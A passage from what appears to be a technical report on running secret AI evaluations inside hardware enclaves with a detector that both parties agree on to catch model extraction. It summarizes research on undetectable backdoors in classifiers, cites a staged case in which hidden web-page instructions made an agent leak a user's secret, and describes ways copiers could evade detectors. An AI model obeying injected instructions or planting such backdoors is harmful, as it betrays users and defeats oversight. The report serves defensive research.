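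BlindBox would be the hardest to extend. It makes repeated pieces of text look unrelated so that the device's operator can't guess words from how often they occur. But repetition revealed the prompt template that Anthropic saw in tens of thousands of variations. An operator who could see the repetition could also learn a lot about an evaluator's test, since many tests use a template too.

The enclave is the easiest to extend, because its program can store data during a session. The monitor would have to reduce each question to a short list of numbers or keep a running score, as the statistical detectors do, because the full history would be too long for it. Ten thousand questions of 300 words come to about 4 million tokens, far more than an 8-billion-parameter model can process at once.

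Looking up past questions creates another leak, because the host may be able to see which parts of memory a program reads. In Duddu and He's database task, someone who saw which records an ordinary search read could pick out a relevant one 63% of the time. This fell to 5% when the program read every record in the same order for every question. Reading every record made searches much slower, but a detector that compares each new question with all earlier ones already does this.

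### What a proof would cost in place of hardware trust

If the hardware fails, the enclave's signature on a verdict can't be trusted. Duddu and He leave physical and side-channel attacks on the hardware out of their analysis. A zero-knowledge proof would remain valid even then. The evaluator would publish a fingerprint of each question, run the detector on its own machine and prove that the fingerprinted questions passed. The enclave would then accept only questions that match the fingerprints. The evaluator wouldn't have to give any of the owner's detection software access to its questions.

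In the proof system that Grubbs and colleagues used, whoever generates the setup file could forge proofs but could not learn the client's secrets, so the model's owner would want to generate the file.

In Grubbs and colleagues' larger tests on encrypted traffic, proving took about 13 seconds per million multiplications. The rough estimates below apply that rate to detectors of different sizes. All but the last two rows assume that the owner accepts a list of 384 numbers as a summary of each question. In the last two rows, the proof covers a neural network reading a question of 100 tokens.

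| What the evaluator proves | Multiplications | Time on the 2022 system |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison of 10,000 questions with 300 fixed vectors, as in Khilar's monitor | 1.2 billion | About 4 hours |
| Comparison of every pair among 10,000 questions | 19 billion | About 3 days |
| One question read by a small network with 20 million weights | 2 billion | About 7 hours |
| One question read by a monitor with 8 billion weights | 800 billion | About 4 months |

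The first two rows leave out a necessary step. A dishonest evaluator could invent the lists of numbers, so the proof would also have to show that the agreed network produced them from the questions. Proving this for 1,000 questions with the small network would take about 300 days. Memory would also be a problem, since the setup file would be around 300 gigabytes even for one question.

Current methods probably need much less computation. Duddu and He cite a 2024 proof system designed for language models. Grubbs and colleagues point out that some proof systems are far faster for the prover and slower for the checker, and an owner who checks one proof per session can wait. If proving were a thousand times faster, the small network could process 1,000 questions in about seven hours, which an evaluator could do the night before. The large monitor would still need almost three hours per question.

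Signing the same facts inside an enclave adds very little running time. In Duddu and He's document task, fingerprints and hardware signatures added 0.07% to 0.13%, plus about a minute at the start to fingerprint the answering model.

A proof about the questions would also replace only part of what the hardware does. The model still has to answer questions that its owner can't read, and doing that without an enclave means running the model under a cryptographic protocol, which took more than 200 times as long in Rajore and colleagues' measurements. As long as an enclave runs the model, anyone who breaks the enclave can read the questions or the weights directly. The proof is therefore most useful to an evaluator who trusts the enclave but not the owner's detector. It suits a fixed list of questions better than a conversation, where the evaluator would need a new proof before every message.

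## A worked design for a detector that both parties agree on

Google's pilot showed that an owner and an evaluator can each keep a secret in the same enclave, and Duddu and He showed that a monitor can work there too. The design below combines the two to look for extraction. It is an illustration, and any error rate without a named source is invented to make the arithmetic concrete.

Suppose an evaluator has 5,000 secret questions about chemical and biological weapons. It wants the model's full answers because its own experts will judge how dangerous they are. The model is unreleased, so the owner could lose a lot if the evaluator is actually trying to copy it. The owner hosts the machine, which keeps the weights away from the evaluator but lets the owner measure running time and encrypted traffic.

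### One session from start to finish

The steps follow the procedure of Trask and colleagues and add a detector, a rehearsal, a fixed release time and a way to settle disputes.

1. The two sides sign a contract that names the subject of the test and caps the session at 5,000 questions and each answer at 300 words. The enclave will release text only, without token probabilities. The contract also says what follows an alarm and names a neutral arbiter.
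2. They write the detector together. Each keeps the source code and its fingerprint, so neither can change the detector unnoticed.
3. They rehearse with a small public model in place of the secret one. The owner sends the queries it would use to copy a model, the evaluator sends public test sets on its subject, and they set the detector's threshold from the results.
4. Each side asks the enclave for an attestation and checks every fingerprint, including the detector's.
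5. The owner sends the weights and the evaluator sends the questions.
6. The model answers all the questions while the detector reads them. The answers stay in the enclave.
7. At an hour that both sides chose beforehand, the enclave releases the result. If there was no alarm, the evaluator receives all 5,000 answers. If there was one, it receives only a score, such as the share of questions that the model refused. The owner receives nothing in either case.
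8. An evaluator who disputes an alarm can go to the arbiter.

*Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) proposes a general way to lock in such an agreement. Before the environment starts, the parties negotiate a description of what it may do, and the attestation covers the program that enforces this description. That program can give each component only the permissions it needs. The detector only has to read the questions and pass on one bit, so it would get no access to the network or the disk.

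On an ordinary API, a slow alarm does harm because the copier already has the answers by then. In this design, nothing leaves until the session ends, so stopping a suspicious session early would save only computing time.

### The baseline problem

Honest tests, like extraction, are systematic, narrow and unlike ordinary use, so a detector that looks for those traits will flag both.

Khilar designed the two-scale detector to recognise machine-generated training data, expecting such data to cover a subject thoroughly without near-duplicates. But questions written by people set it off in 94% of weeks, compared with 79% for generated ones. Rewording each generated problem four times, which should have hidden the pattern, lowered detection only from 88% to 80%. Khilar also tried a classifier trained to tell datasets from chat. It caught no campaigns at a 1% false alarm rate, because every week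 the accounts that looked most like datasets were honest.

A baseline made of honest evaluations would avoid this, but it would be small. If the two sides find 20 public test sets on dangerous chemistry and biology, and none sets off the detector, the true false positive rate could still be as high as 14%, because a detector with that rate would pass all 20 about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰). Cutting each set into 50 pieces would give 1,000 clean sessions but hardly any more evidence, because pieces of the same test resemble each other. Khilar gives the same warning about the development data, where 960 windows without a false alarm came from only 24 weeks. Those weeks show that the rate is below about 12%, rather than below the 0.3% that 960 independent windows would support.

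A frozen detector's threshold can go out of date. Thresholds that Khilar set once on early weeks gave false alarms in 12% of later weeks instead of the intended 1%. The two sides should therefore agree on a threshold for each evaluation and keep the old ones to see how far the threshold drifts.

### Checking the questions against the declared subject

A narrower check tests whether the questions match the subject the evaluator declared. The two sides collect 2,000 public example questions, half about chemical and biological weapons and half about other subjects, including the mathematics and programming that copiers usually want. A small public language model turns every question into a list of numbers, as in Khilar's monitor. The detector flags a secret question if the example with the closest list is about one of the other subjects.

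Suppose this rule wrongly flags 0.1% of honest questions, and the flags are independent. An honest session of 5,000 questions then has five flags on average. A detector that raised the alarm at the first flag would do so in 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or 99.3%, of honest sessions. Raising the threshold to 12 flags reduces that to about 0.5%.

Flags in a real test may not be independent. Suppose the 5,000 questions are 100 originals with 50 wordings each, and the detector flags either all the wordings of a question or none. The average is still five flags, but they come in groups of 50. The chance that the detector flags at least one group is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 9.5%, so the same threshold gives about 19 times as many false alarms. Counting each original once would solve this, provided the detector can recognise the rewordings.

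The check will also be weaker when the declared subject is close to one that copiers want. For example, a test of hacking skills contains many questions that look like ordinary programming.

### How often an alarm would be right

Now suppose that 1 evaluator in 100 is a copier, and that the detector catches 90% of copiers and wrongly flags 1% of honest sessions. Of 10,000 sessions, 100 come from copiers, and the detector flags 90 of them. It also flags 99 of the 9,900 honest sessions. Copiers therefore account for 90 of the 189 flagged sessions, or about 48%.

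The result depends heavily on the false positive rate, which is the number the parties know least about. Khilar advises providers to budget for twice the intended rate. At a false positive rate of 2%, about 31% of alarms would be correct. At 10%, which 20 clean test sets could not rule out, only 8% would be.

An alarm this unreliable doesn't justify accusing anyone, but it can justify withholding a transcript, because an honest evaluator then loses some detail while a copier loses nearly everything. The arbiter can then run a second check to tell the two apart. If it confirms 90% of the correct alarms and 5% of the false ones, 81 correct alarms and about 5 false ones remain, so about 94% of confirmed alarms are correct.

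### What the owner learns from an alarm

The owner receives nothing in this design, but most owners would want to know when the detector raises an alarm. A message that can take N different forms carries at most log₂ N bits, so the two parties can calculate the most that each kind of report could reveal about the queries.

| What the owner sees | Possible outcomes | Most it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
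| One verdict at a fixed time | 2 | 1 bit |
| A verdict after every 500 questions, with the run stopping at the first alarm | 11 | 3.5 bits |
| The run stopping at once when an alarm goes off | 5,001 | 12.3 bits |
| A verdict on every question | 2⁵⁰⁰⁰ | 5,000 bits |

The 5,001 outcomes are a stop after any one of the 5,000 questions, plus a run with no stop. If each alert also included one of eight categories and one of four severity levels, it could carry another five bits.

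A single verdict usually reveals much less than its maximum of one bit. If honest sessions set off the alarm 1% of the time, the average is 0.08 bits, because the owner nearly always sees the result it expected. The maximum matters when the owner has designed the detector to answer some other question about the session.

### How an owner could write a detector that spies

Suppose the owner wants to know whether the test covers nerve agents and offers to compile the example questions. Its list for chemical and biological weapons leaves out nerve agents, and its list for other subjects includes everyday questions about pesticides, which are chemically related. If the evaluator has 600 questions about nerve agents, most of them are closest to a pesticide question, so the detector flags them and the alarm goes off, which would not happen for a test without nerve agents.

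The code looks harmless because it only compares distances. The owner can hide the trick in the data, where an omission is harder to notice than a suspicious entry. Even with one verdict per session, an owner who changes the lists each time could distinguish 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possibilities over ten sessions with the same questions. Discussing OpenAI's similar system for customers, Shiina and colleagues point out that limiting the signal from each review leaves open how much repeated reviews reveal in total.

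The evaluator can defend itself well by running its real questions through its own copy of the detector before the session. It would see hundreds of flags and know that something was wrong. It can then write the list for its own subject and cover many more topics than it intends to test. It should not ask for more examples about nerve agents, because that would reveal to the owner what it is testing.

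An honest evaluator who practises this way will also find false alarms in advance and can replace the few questions that cause them. For a fixed list of questions, the detector then mainly limits what the evaluator may send. Unexpected alarms would come mostly from tests in which the evaluator's code writes new messages during the run.

### Three ways to limit what the owner learns

If the detector always reports at a fixed time, the timing of the alarm reveals no information. The enclave has to keep answering queries after the detector reaches a decision, because the host would notice if the GPU went idle. At worst, this wastes nearly a whole run of computing.

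Acting on the verdict only inside the enclave also removes the report. But the host can still measure how much data leaves the machine, and 5,000 answers of 300 words come to about 10 megabytes, while a score takes a few bytes. The enclave therefore has to pad the score to the size of the answers. The owner might still infer the verdict later, for example if the evaluator publishes an analysis that quotes the answers.

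The enclave can randomise the alarm so that the owner gets some information about the verdict but can't be sure of it. With a privacy parameter ε, the enclave reports the true verdict with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε) and the opposite verdict otherwise. At ε = 1 the report is correct 73% of the time, so a reported alarm is about 2.7 times as likely when the true verdict is an alarm as when it is not. The owner can then learn at most 0.16 bits from the report, compared with 1 bit if the enclave always reported the true verdict.

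This protection makes the alarm almost useless. With the same copiers and error rates as before, the enclave would report an alarm for 27% of honest sessions, and only 2.5% of alarms would be right, down from 48%. At ε = 5, the report matches the detector's result 99.3% of the time and 35% of alarms are right, but the evaluator has little protection left. An owner could average reports over many sessions to estimate how common alarms are, but 40 sessions at ε = 1 would leave a margin of error of about 30 percentage points, too wide to distinguish an alarm rate of 1% from one of 10%.

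Random errors also average out if the owner can ask the same question repeatedly. A majority vote over eleven reports on the same test at ε = 1 gives the true verdict 95% of the time. Acting inside the enclave seems the better remedy, because the owner learns less and the evaluator gets a correct verdict.

A detector can also leak the owner's information to the evaluator. In *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (2023), Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues studied a filter that stops GitHub's Copilot, a programming assistant, from repeating its training data. By noting which pieces of public code the filter blocked, they worked out that the data dated from about October 2021. In a simulation with a similar filter on a small model, they recovered about 90% of 1,000 secret keys, using around 340,000 queries per key. A detector built from the owner's training data, as FDINet and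 SAME are, could expose that data through its verdicts. The example questions should therefore be public.

### Hidden triggers in a learned detector

A neural network trained on thousands of honest and dishonest sessions might be a more accurate detector. But whoever trains it could hide a backdoor in it, a secret way to change its verdict. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that buys a program for approving loans. The seller keeps a key that shows how to alter a few digits of any application so that the program approves it. The program works normally on everything else, so the bank's accuracy tests don't reveal the backdoor.

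"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves two results under standard cryptographic assumptions. First, any classifier can carry a backdoor based on digital signatures, and nobody without the key can use queries to find even one input on which the backdoored classifier differs from the original. Second, for certain simple networks, the backdoor stays hidden even from someone who has the weights and the training data. In the second case, the cheating trainer follows the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers.

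The stronger proof covers classifiers trained on random Fourier features, the same kind of random vectors that Khilar's monitor uses to summarise prompts. Khilar doesn't train a classifier on them, so the proof doesn't apply directly, but it is a reason not to let one side choose the vectors. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest generating the randomness jointly. This is simple in an enclave, because each side can send a secret random number and the program can derive the vectors from the sum. Their other remedies are weaker, because some backdoors survive further training, and adding noise to the inputs helps only if the defender knows how large the attacker's changes are.

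A signature backdoor would mostly help a copier who had trained the detector, since the copier could adjust its queries to pass. An owner who wants to know whether one particular question is in the test would use a trigger that needs no adjustment. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation*, study this kind as a game:

1. The attacker picks an honest function f.
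2. Chance picks an input x* as the trigger.
3. The attacker replaces f with a function f* that gives a different answer on x* but agrees with f almost everywhere else.
4. The defender receives either f with an ordinary input or f* with the trigger, and has to tell which.

If functions of this kind can be learned efficiently from examples, the defender can win by learning from random examples what the function normally does, then comparing its prediction for the input in question with the actual output. But for arbitrary programs of moderate size, no efficient defender can do much better than guessing, again under cryptographic assumptions.

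Small decision trees can be defended against a trigger for a single input with no more computation than running the tree once. Such a trigger has to sit at the end of a long chain of conditions, so the defender checks how many conditions led to the verdict. In a tree with 64 leaves, at most 64/2²⁰, or about 6 in 100,000, of random inputs reach a leaf that lies 20 or more conditions deep, so rejecting every verdict from such a leaf would hardly affect honest inputs. The proof assumes yes-or-no inputs with every combination equally likely. Real questions don't meet that assumption, but the principle carries over to reading a detector's code, where a rule with twenty conditions needs an explanation.

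These results favour a short detector that both sides can read, even if a trained one makes fewer errors. The design still contains one network that nobody can read, the small model that turns questions into numbers. The parties can choose a model that neither of them trained and that was published before the evaluation was planned. They can also compare the detector's results with those it gives when using a second such model.

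### Keeping a history across sessions

When the enclave shuts down, the detector's memory disappears, so an evaluator could stay just below the threshold in every session. OpenAI describes the same weakness in its existing checks for customers whose data it doesn't keep. Those checks are applied to each interaction separately, but some serious risks become visible only across several interactions.

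The enclave can store a single running score for each evaluator instead of the questions. The score starts at 1. After each session, the detector adds that session to a set of honest past sessions and calculates p, the share of sessions in the set with at least as many flags as the new one. It multiplies the score by 0.5/√p. An unremarkable session with p = 0.5 multiplies the score by about 0.7, and one with p = 0.01 multiplies it by 5. The enclave notifies the owner when the score reaches 100.

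For an honest evaluator, p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the average multiplier is 1. The evaluator is like a gambler who starts with one coin and makes only fair bets. The gambler's chance of ever reaching 100 coins is at most 1%, so the false positive rate is at most 1% over any number of sessions, as long as the baseline is sound. Khilar used a running test with the same guarantee, and it took about three weeks to flag even an obvious campaign.

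A small baseline makes the test slower. With 20 past sessions in the baseline, the lowest possible p is 1/21, which multiplies the score by about 2.3. A copier that had more flags in every session than any baseline session would reach 100 in its sixth session, having collected up to 30,000 answers. The owner should therefore also cap the number of sessions per evaluator.

Whoever stores the score might replace it with an old copy. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of confidential computing for AI agents, warns that software can pass attestation while using old data that an attacker has restored. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI previews privacy-focused system for detecting AI misuse*, OpenAI's system would leave customers' content on their own infrastructure, or on OpenAI's under encryption keys that the customers control. That helps protect customers' privacy, but an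 evaluator who stored its own score could restore yesterday's copy and erase the effect of a suspicious session.

Shiina and colleagues solve this with a ledger that runs in its own enclaves and numbers each user's records in order. A reader sends a fresh random number, and the ledger signs it together with the number of the latest record. If any record up to that point is missing or altered, the check fails. The ledger also has a fixed public key, and users confirm that the model's enclave is writing to the same ledger they read from. Otherwise the operator could keep two ledgers and show each side a different one.

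The prototype runs on three machines and needs a majority of them to add a record. In an evaluation, the owner, the evaluator and the arbiter could run one each, so that no single party could rewind or destroy the history. If too many machines fail at once, the records become unreadable, so the contract should say whether an evaluator whose history is lost may start again.

A separate history for each evaluator can't reveal that several evaluators are working together, but pooling their questions would create a serious leak. Debenedetti and colleagues tested a detector that compares each new picture with those of all users and rejects close matches. It rejected all 1,000 pictures that other users had already sent and none of the 1,000 that nobody had, so anyone could find out whether a particular picture had been sent before. They warn that extraction detectors that pool queries from all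 users would have the same flaw. In an evaluation, an owner could pose as another evaluator and submit guesses at the secret questions. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest requiring a random number of similar past queries before the detector reacts, but they didn't test this. Until that is tested, separate histories seem safer, and the owner has to rely on contracts and background checks to find evaluators who work together.

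### Settling a disputed alarm

An evaluator who believes an alarm was false needs to show that its questions were honest without giving them to the owner. The enclave can help by writing a sealed log of each question's fingerprint and the detector's verdict on it. Each fingerprint should include a random number that only the evaluator receives, because otherwise anyone with the log could guess a question, compute its fingerprint and look for a match.

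The arbiter then picks some of the original questions at random, so that the evaluator can't pick only the most innocent. The evaluator hands them over, and the fingerprints prove that the model answered them. A sample of 50 exposes only 1% of the test. If half of the questions were off the declared subject, the sample would almost certainly include some. If only 5% were, it would miss them all about 8% of the time (0.95⁵⁰), so the arbiter should also ask for the questions that the detector flagged.

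A program could do the reading instead. In Shiina and colleagues' demonstration, hidden instructions in a web page caused an AI agent to leak a user's secret. A second agent read the saved conversation inside the enclave and sent the company a report that named the cause and left out the secret. This was a single staged example with invented data. A free-text report could reveal more than intended, so for a disputed alarm the program could choose from a short list of findings, such as "on the declared subject" and "mostly mathematics".

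The same system would let the evaluator check that the owner received nothing else. Before any user data leaves the enclave, the ledger records its exact contents, the recipient and the stated reason, and the user can read the record later. Writing each record took about 43 milliseconds, which is negligible for a session that releases one result. The record doesn't prevent a leak, and it can't show whether an innocent-looking message contains a hidden code. Shiina and colleagues assume a company will avoid tricks that leave permanent evidence.

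Disputing an alarm reveals that it occurred. An honest evaluator can decide whether the full answers justify that disclosure, while a copier will probably stay silent and lose the transcript.

### What a dishonest evaluator could still do

The simplest way to evade the detector is to declare one subject and send questions about another. The detector mostly stops this. If it flags 90% of mathematics questions in a test about weapons, twenty such questions would add about 18 flags to the usual five and almost certainly set off the alarm. Adding dummy queries doesn't hide them, because the detector counts flags instead of averaging over the session.

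A copier could instead use its own copy of the detector to pick questions that pass. If the detector misses 10% of mathematics questions, a public collection of 50,000 contains about 5,000 that would get through. In Khilar's test of a similar attack on the two-scale detector, a copier who knew the statistic and ordered its prompts accordingly cut detection from 80% to 31% without any dummy queries.

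The enclave can make practice runs less reliable by comparing the questions with a random selection of the examples, drawn after the upload. Questions that only just pass in practice might then fail. But honest evaluators could not be sure of the verdict beforehand either, so this variant suits owners who will accept more disputes.

Splitting the extraction over several sessions works only up to the session cap, and the running score adds up any flags. Splitting it over several evaluators who seem unconnected gets around both. One of them might even send the most suspicious queries so that the others aren't flagged. When Khilar's copier gave its most distinctive queries to five of its 50 accounts, an early version of the monitor flagged only those five. Covert learning, which nobody has extended to language models, would get past any efficient detector, but the question cap makes the published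 methods impractical.

The detector cannot stop an evaluator from running a genuine test that also produces good training data. Someone who declares a mathematics test and sends 5,000 mathematics questions breaks no rule, and the questions don't reveal what they plan to do with the answers. The owner can only limit what leaves the enclave, so the contract should specify what form the results take for each declared subject. For example, an evaluator could receive full answers to questions about weapons, many of which a well-behaved model refuses, but only scores for mathematics and programming.

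As a compromise for evaluators who need to check the automated grader, the enclave could release a random sample of 200 of the 5,000 answers, which it would choose itself after the run. If the grader is wrong about 5% of the time, this sample would measure its error rate to within about 3 percentage points. A copier would get 4% of the training data it wanted. Khilar did not test the main student on so few answers, so the right sample size is still a guess.
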